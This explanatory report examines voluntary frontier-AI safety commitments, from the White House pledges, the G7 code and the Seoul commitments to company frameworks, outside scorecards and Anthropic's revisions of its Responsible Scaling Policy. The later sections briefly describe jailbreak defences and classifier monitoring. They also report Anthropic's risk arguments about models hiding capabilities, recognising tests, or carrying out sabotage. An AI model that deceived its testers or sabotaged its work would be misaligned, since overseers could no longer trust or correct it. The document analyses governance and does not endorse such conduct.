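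The study recommends that governments asking for such pledges word each commitment precisely and specify what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should also fit commitments to each company's role, because it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights. Finally, they should make public verification possible, for example by having each company report after six months on what it had done for each commitment.

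The third recommendation would have helped most here. Companies had been judging their own compliance generously. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers did not count this as sharing beyond public disclosure. They praised Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a web page that matches the company's practices to each of its pledges, though this is also the company's own account.

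### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

Reporting to the government in confidence avoids some of the conflict between openness and security. President Biden required such reporting on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a powerful general-purpose model with potentially dangerous uses. Until the Commerce Department set different thresholds, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

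Companies had to tell the government about three things:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what they had done to make it safer

Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

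The order dealt with many of the same subjects as the pledges. Unlike the pledges, it set a numerical threshold for reporting, so a company could work out in advance whether it had to report. It also required companies to report planned training, so officials could learn about a model before it existed. But the order set no level of danger at which a company had to stop, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to block a release.

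The order was binding, but Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order at will, unlike a statute. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary pledges stayed in place. The companies had intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The G7 code

The G7 announced its code two days before the Bletchley summit, on the same day Biden signed his order, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions. Several closely follow the White House commitments, sometimes word for word.

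Under Action 1 of the G7 code, developers should use both internal and independent outside testing, in secure environments and at several checkpoints in a model's life, particularly before release. The code's list of risks resembles the White House's, but adds models that train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or sector.

Action 2 of the G7 code covers monitoring after release, which the White House pledges had mostly left out. It says developers should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a model is in use, and act on what they find. It also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents.

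Under Action 3 of the G7 code, developers should publish a report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and red-teaming results, and keep it up to date. Action 4 covers sharing information, including about incidents, and Action 6 covers securing model weights.

The code is also slightly firmer than the eight White House commitments on limiting dangerous capabilities. The G7 wrote in its introduction that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. None of the White House commitments comes as close to requiring developers to stop. However, the G7 did not define a substantial risk, and much of the rest of the code applies only "as appropriate".

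### Reports that nobody checks

The G7 code has a regular system of reporting, which the White House pledges never had. The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways of monitoring whether companies were following the code. In response, the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation tests models before they leave development and whether it has an insider-threat programme. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year, but does not review or verify them.

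The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the first 24 ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models. A reader therefore often can't tell whether a developer tested a given model for a given danger, which the model report is meant to show.

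The two leading specialist developers took very different approaches in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives fairly full answers. Before launching GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. The report also describes monitoring for misuse and ways for outsiders to report incidents.

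Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) only direct the reader to a section of the company's website. When asked whether it had an insider-threat programme, Anthropic gave a reference instead of a yes or no. The information may well be on the website, but Anthropic can change the site at any time, so the filing is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025.

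The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) was more positive. Based on what 20 organisations reported about themselves, it said that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with a simpler format for small companies and separate questions for organisations that develop models and those that only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to file reports under it. By 19 November, reports from about 20 of them had appeared.

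The OECD published 35 reports in 2026, up from 25 the year before. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again. An unnamed American company also filed, probably Google, which had filed in 2025. Many of the new filers, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP, are far from developing frontier AI. Amazon and Mistral had pledged to use the new version, but neither had a report on the 2026 list by 19 November. Meta and xAI are not named as filers in either year.

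## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release. Neither the White House pledges nor the G7 code had included this commitment. The companies made the promise at an AI summit in Seoul, which the South Korean and British governments co-hosted. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and added more organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025.

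The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more had joined by February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Unlike the companies that signed the White House commitments, the group included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

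Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That gave the original sixteen about nine months. They also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments of July 2023 in nearly the same words. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that can "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments therefore cover a company that only catches up with its rivals, while the White House commitments arguably did not. But each company decides whether its own models qualify.

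### The eight commitments in order

Commitment I is to assess a model's risks throughout its life. A company must do this before deploying the model, but it has to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". That phrase appears four times in the eight commitments, and it also qualifies the use of results from outside evaluators and governments. The companies also left "deploying" undefined. A company could claim that use by its own staff doesn't count as deployment, or that a public trial doesn't. Google argued something close to the second claim in 2025.

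In Commitment II, companies agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to them. A company can define these thresholds by capability alone or also take safeguards into account. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might still pose a tolerable risk if filters and identity checks stop nearly everyone who would misuse it. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but the company makes the final choice.

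Commitment III is to "articulate" how the company will identify and apply safeguards, such as changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, to keep risk within the thresholds. Because the verb is "articulate", a company can meet this commitment by describing safeguards it has not built yet.

Commitment IV is the most important of the eight. A company sets out explicit processes for a model that reaches a risk threshold, and continues to develop or deploy the model only if the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The G7 had written that developers should avoid substantial risks, but had not tied stopping to a threshold. The weakness of Commitment IV is that the company itself assesses the remaining risk, so it decides whether it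 has to stop. But the wording contains no exception for competition, so a company above the threshold must stop even if a rival has already released something equally dangerous.

Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to carry out the earlier commitments, including checks on whether safeguards still work. The companies named no amount of money or staff, so it would be hard to show that one of them had broken this commitment.

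In Commitment VI, the companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments and to assign roles and sufficient resources for doing so. Each company has therefore promised to follow what its framework describes. Accountability is internal, though, and the companies did not agree to an outside audit.

Under Commitment VII, companies agree to be open with the public about how they carry out the first six commitments. They can withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. Companies should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitment sets no deadline for publishing results for a new model.

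Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders could still comply, but it would have to disclose that.

The companies added that their approaches might change, and that they would publish any changes with their reasons. Allowing for changes was sensible because testing methods go out of date within months. But a company can also weaken the framework that the commitments required it to write, and cite the commitments to justify doing so.

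### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, shows that twelve of the twenty signatories had one by December 2025.

| Record by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Late, or only a draft at first | Nvidia, xAI |
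| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The split between on-time and late frameworks is approximate because METR's list doesn't give exact publication dates. An early version of the list has nothing from Nvidia and only a draft from xAI. By March 2025 METR counted twelve policies, so Nvidia was probably a few weeks late. xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

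The deadline seems to have had an effect. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, and seven months later there were twelve. Some companies may have been preparing for European law anyway, but the rush of new policies around the Paris summit suggests that the promise made a difference.

The companies that published nothing have faced only slight consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers on safety, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral got the lowest grade of the nine companies in the index. It is unclear whether 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute published anything later in 2026.

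### What the twelve frameworks have in common

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. Its counts appear below alongside the Seoul commitments.

| Commitment | Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Stated times or frequency for evaluations | 9 |
| I | Evaluations designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 |
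| III | Security for model weights | 11 |
| III | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| IV | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| V | Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| VI | Internal or external accountability | 12 |

Companies were most willing to make promises that still let them release a model. Every framework includes safeguards and a plan for updates, but a quarter have no conditions for halting deployment and a third have none for halting development. In Commitment IV, signatories agreed to set both kinds of conditions, which is arguably the central promise of the Seoul text. At the end of 2025, only six of the twenty had done so: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

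The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. G42's covered only the first two, and Meta's covered only those and chemical weapons. Cohere's is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considered the research on them too immature.

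### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The version METR examined has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A model reaches one of the misuse levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

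Google pairs its levels with security standards for the weights, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and explains why each level needs its standard. It is less definite about what it will do, as it "recommends" security levels, lists safeguards it "may" use, and aims to tell governments if a model reaches a level and poses a material risk to overall public safety. It set no level of acceptable risk for misalignment because, it said, those thresholds were still exploratory.

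Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated hack of a well-protected company or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each, it describes scenarios that would lead to it and the abilities a model would need. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. If a model reaches that threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta will stop development.

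That word can change whether a model reaches a company's threshold. Suppose a new model gives novices real help with a known pathogen, and a rival's freely available model already gives the same help. Google would compare the new model with a world that has no generative AI, so it could well reach Google's threshold. Meta could conclude that the same model enables nothing unique and does not reach its critical threshold. Both companies would have followed their frameworks. Meta's approach has some logic, since withholding a model does little good if everyone can already get an equivalent. But two companies could each cite the other's model as a reason not to stop.

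xAI covers malicious use and loss of control. It gives an unusually concrete picture of the harm it wants to avoid, which is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It also publishes five steps on the path to a biological or chemical weapon at which a model might help. But xAI says very little about its safeguards. On protecting its weights, it states only that it has appropriate security standards. In an emergency, it "may" temporarily shut the system down.

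xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework came out the next month without them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the tests being too easy to mean much. But this is the situation that setting thresholds in advance was meant to prevent, and a reader of the final framework alone would never know that it had happened.

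### How the written promises scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of danger.

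A framework could score from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that all the companies had been scored consistently.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the companies on every criterion would have scored 54%. For instance, it could combine G42's committee of senior managers for AI risk, OpenAI's safety advisory group, and Anthropic's testing schedule, which is tied to both time and computing power. None of this requires a technical breakthrough, so the gap between 18% and 54% is the study's most useful result.

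The 54% also reflects gaps common to every company. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks that may get through, or expressed its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, although Commitment VIII covers companies' relationship with those evaluators.

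These percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, and a young industry was likely to score poorly against standards that airlines developed over decades. The scores also depend on the weights they chose. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

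More importantly, the study scores only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Nobody checked whether they did it, as was also true of the scores for the White House pledges. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model report, and this had no effect on its score. The researchers also didn't judge whether a practice was any good, so a company could get credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. They chose this scope because frameworks are formal commitments and are easier to compare than model reports, which vary widely even within one company. Only independent audits could show whether companies do what their frameworks say.

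### Grades that include conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also assesses companies' conduct. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, including what tests they ran and what harm their products had reportedly caused. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, who could weight the indicators as they liked, then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

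The table shows the results of both assessments for each Seoul signatory that appears in at least one. The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but a C in its grade table, and the C fits the underlying score of 2.28.

| Company | SaferAI: framework | Institute: safety frameworks | Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | not graded | not graded |
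| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded | not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F |

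Google and Meta swap places because Google does more testing and research than its framework commits it to. This difference is reasonable, since one study assesses only documents and the other also assesses conduct. Their assessments of the frameworks are not independent, however, because the institute gave its graders SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The studies also assessed different versions of some frameworks, because several companies had rewritten theirs in between. METR lists five versions of the third edition of Anthropic's framework alone, the first from February 2026.

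The index has its own weaknesses. The institute could not verify what companies told it and assumed that official reports were truthful. A company could also manage its models' risks well and still lose credit on two indicators: whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

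Its findings on testing are harder to dismiss. None of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to use by its own staff. It said that employees had used the model broadly for a period before outside testing was finished, which Commitment I allows.

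The graders were most critical of changes to the promise to stop. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made stopping depend on what competitors do. All four were among the six whose frameworks contained both kinds of halting condition in December 2025. A company that continues past its own threshold because a rival has done so is breaking Commitment IV, even if its revised framework allows it. The companies have a serious argument for the changes, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but they already had many competitors when they signed at Seoul and agreed to the commitment without an exception for them.

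A company with a weaker pledge may still hold a model back. A question to ministers in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), tabled on 30 November 2026, refers to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. It is much less clear whether frameworks cause such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, also treated the practical effect of frameworks as uncertain.

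### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most detailed public argument over whether a company had broken the Seoul commitments was about Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", without publishing a model report. On 2 April Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

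The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a different explanation, telling the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google would gather feedback from a limited release first and publish the report when the model was ready for full production. But as TIME pointed out, Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

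Google published a short model report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results from specific evaluations. The results showed significant improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It had not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

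On 29 August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

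Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the testers included the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the Institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the commitment. The case that it did is weak for Commitment I. Google said that it had assessed the model before release, and nothing published so far contradicts this. The commitment required outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google was allowed to give the Institute the model late, although this defeated much of the purpose of asking the Institute to evaluate it. Even PauseAI's background paper for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google violated the "spirit"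 of this commitment.

The late report was a clearer failure, but mostly one of common sense. Under Commitment VII, companies promise public transparency but not by any set date, so a company can publish weeks after release and claim to have complied. Google's "experimental" label does little to excuse the delay, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have it, whatever the company calls the release, and the public needs to know about its risks then.

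PauseAI's best argument is that Google "explicitly violated" Commitment VIII. Reporters asked in April whether a government had tested the model, but Google did not say publicly until August, five months after release. On the more natural reading, the commitment requires disclosure for each model, so Google was in breach until it answered TIME. A company could answer that the commitment requires only a general account of how it works with outsiders, but then the public could not find out whether anyone independent had examined a particular model.

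Other developers also published reports late or not at all. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition gives developers this discretion, so a model can be one of the best in the world and still fall outside the commitments if its developer has a better one.

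All three of the letter's demands would have closed gaps in the Seoul text. None of the governments that had announced the commitments could enforce them, and Britain's plans for an AI law were already behind schedule.

### No shared thresholds

The signatories had said that their thresholds should align with international agreements that their home governments had joined, but the Paris summit in February 2025 produced no agreement for them to align with. Its main statement promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that policies for growth should come before safety. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 also set no common thresholds for severe risks, so each company kept using its own.

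British MPs have since argued that companies should not make this choice. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's rules on AI, the first being that they do not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for the decision. Under the Seoul commitments, if a company and a public body disagreed about whether a model is safe, the company's assessment would prevail, and the committee noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees no action in such cases.

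On 3 December, in its answer to the question about Anthropic, the government made a more modest offer, telling the UK Parliament that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Testing standards would make it easier to compare companies' results, but governments would still have to agree on which results are bad enough to stop a release.

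## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to pause rather than build a model it could not make safe, a promise that was later central to the Seoul commitments. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

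### Safety levels and a promise to pause

Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that set how carefully laboratories must handle a pathogen. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could provide some dangerous information, but little that a search engine wouldn't supply. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to work out the tests for that level by the time the company had an ASL-3 model.

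Each level came with safeguards against theft of the weights and against misuse by customers. If Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic could keep this promise only if it noticed dangerous capabilities in time, so it said it would test whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold. The tests also had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still be below the danger level.

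### Looser tests and a new burden of proof

A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not followed all of this, and its policy page lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had also replaced some of its autonomy tests without first amending the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

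Version 2.0, released in October 2024, relaxed several of the rules. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had rushed the testers. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates because nobody could calculate such a buffer with confidence. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led to more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

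These reasons were sensible, but an outsider can't really check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, the way they could check whether Anthropic had missed a date or left out a buffer. One change made the policy stricter. Instead of running a fixed list of tests, Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far from the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model might have crossed it.

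### The third safety level in May 2025

That rule took effect on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests, mainly on biology, had ruled out this ability for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had the ability.

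In October 2024 Anthropic had described the safeguards it planned for this level. Against misuse there would be four layers:

- access controls, so that vetted partners such as safety testers could work with fewer restrictions
- classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model flags suspicious conversations for a stronger one
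- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, including retraining the classifiers

Anthropic planned to replace permanent individual access to model weights with temporary access, for which staff would need a colleague's approval, a hardware key and a stated reason. Computers would run only approved software, and fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the classifiers, access controls, jailbreak hunting and "a number of noteworthy security controls" in its ASL-3 protections.

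Anthropic acted before it was certain partly because its own rule required it to. It also said that starting early would let it refine the protections before it clearly needed them. This was the right decision on the evidence it had, because unnecessary refusals for some biologists would do less harm than the attack that might occur if the danger was real and Anthropic waited for proof.

Two earlier edits had made the step easier. Eight days before the release, in version 2.2, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal a model. In March, it had also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's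 *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that releasing Opus 4 may have meant abandoning one of the company's earliest promises. Anthropic had recorded the change in its documents, but the promise was worth little because the company dropped it seven weeks before it would have applied.

Still, Anthropic kept the main promise in May 2025 because it had safeguards ready when the model might need them. It therefore never had to show whether it would pause without them.

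### The rewrite of February 2026

The threshold for AI research was harder to assess. Since March 2025 the policy had contained two versions of it, one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

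Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards and alignment, which are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all the company's released models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger.

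A Risk Report is more like a legal argument than a table of test scores. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm if it were wrong. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is not an independent judge of whether Claude can be trusted.

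The rewrite also changed the promise to stop.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| When it applies | Whenever safeguards are inadequate | When Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
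| When Anthropic may go on | Once safeguards are adequate | Once there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or once the lead is gone |

The old wording comes from the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The new condition is very hard to meet because Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

Anthropic also promises to delay in a second situation. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions before it continues. But in the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

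The policy does make the choice to go ahead more visible. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers pose the same danger, it must compare its models with theirs in the Risk Report and describe what it did to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects some of the directors, must both approve.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

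Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, not just the most careful one. If it paused and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the newest models and influence the rest of the industry. A single company may also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards Anthropic thinks necessary, such as security against the best-resourced states. Anthropic would therefore rather say what it can do alone and what every developer should have to do than promise something it might be unable to deliver.

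The change also drew on experience. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. It had hoped its example would lead to industry standards and then to laws. Other companies did adopt frameworks, but there was still no agreement on how dangerous particular models were. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company said it changed the policy because of the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

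The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before acting against its earlier promise. But he still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He worries more about what this means if companies or governments ever need to slow down together. Each would have to believe that the others will keep their word when doing so becomes difficult, and the company with the best reputation for safety has now shown that its word can change. He asks why anyone else would make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

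In a second post on the new text, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, and the company itself will judge the "strong argument" the policy calls for. He also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that Anthropic has written down what it thinks would keep the world safe, so if it does less than that while in the lead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

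Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would not make the world safe. But it wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one company stops while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its old promise until that happened, with a public procedure for release from it. The new promise lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

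### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring its earlier commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report, but the full text must now be available to only at least 200 employees rather than all regular staff.

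The policy has four thresholds. The two for chemical and biological weapons appear in the company's model reports as CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | Keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as now |
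| CB-2: novel weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; brief policymakers on the likeliest routes |
| Misalignment | Carry out sabotage, in a job with sensitive access, that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' behaviour and how it monitors them |
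| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work; attempt ambitious security research |

CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that already knows laboratory basics. Without a model's help, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic compares what such a team could do using the model being assessed with what it could have done using the best models of 2023. A rival's newer model therefore can't lower the measured danger, whereas it could under Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe. Anthropic considers competition only afterwards, when it decides how much to do about the danger.

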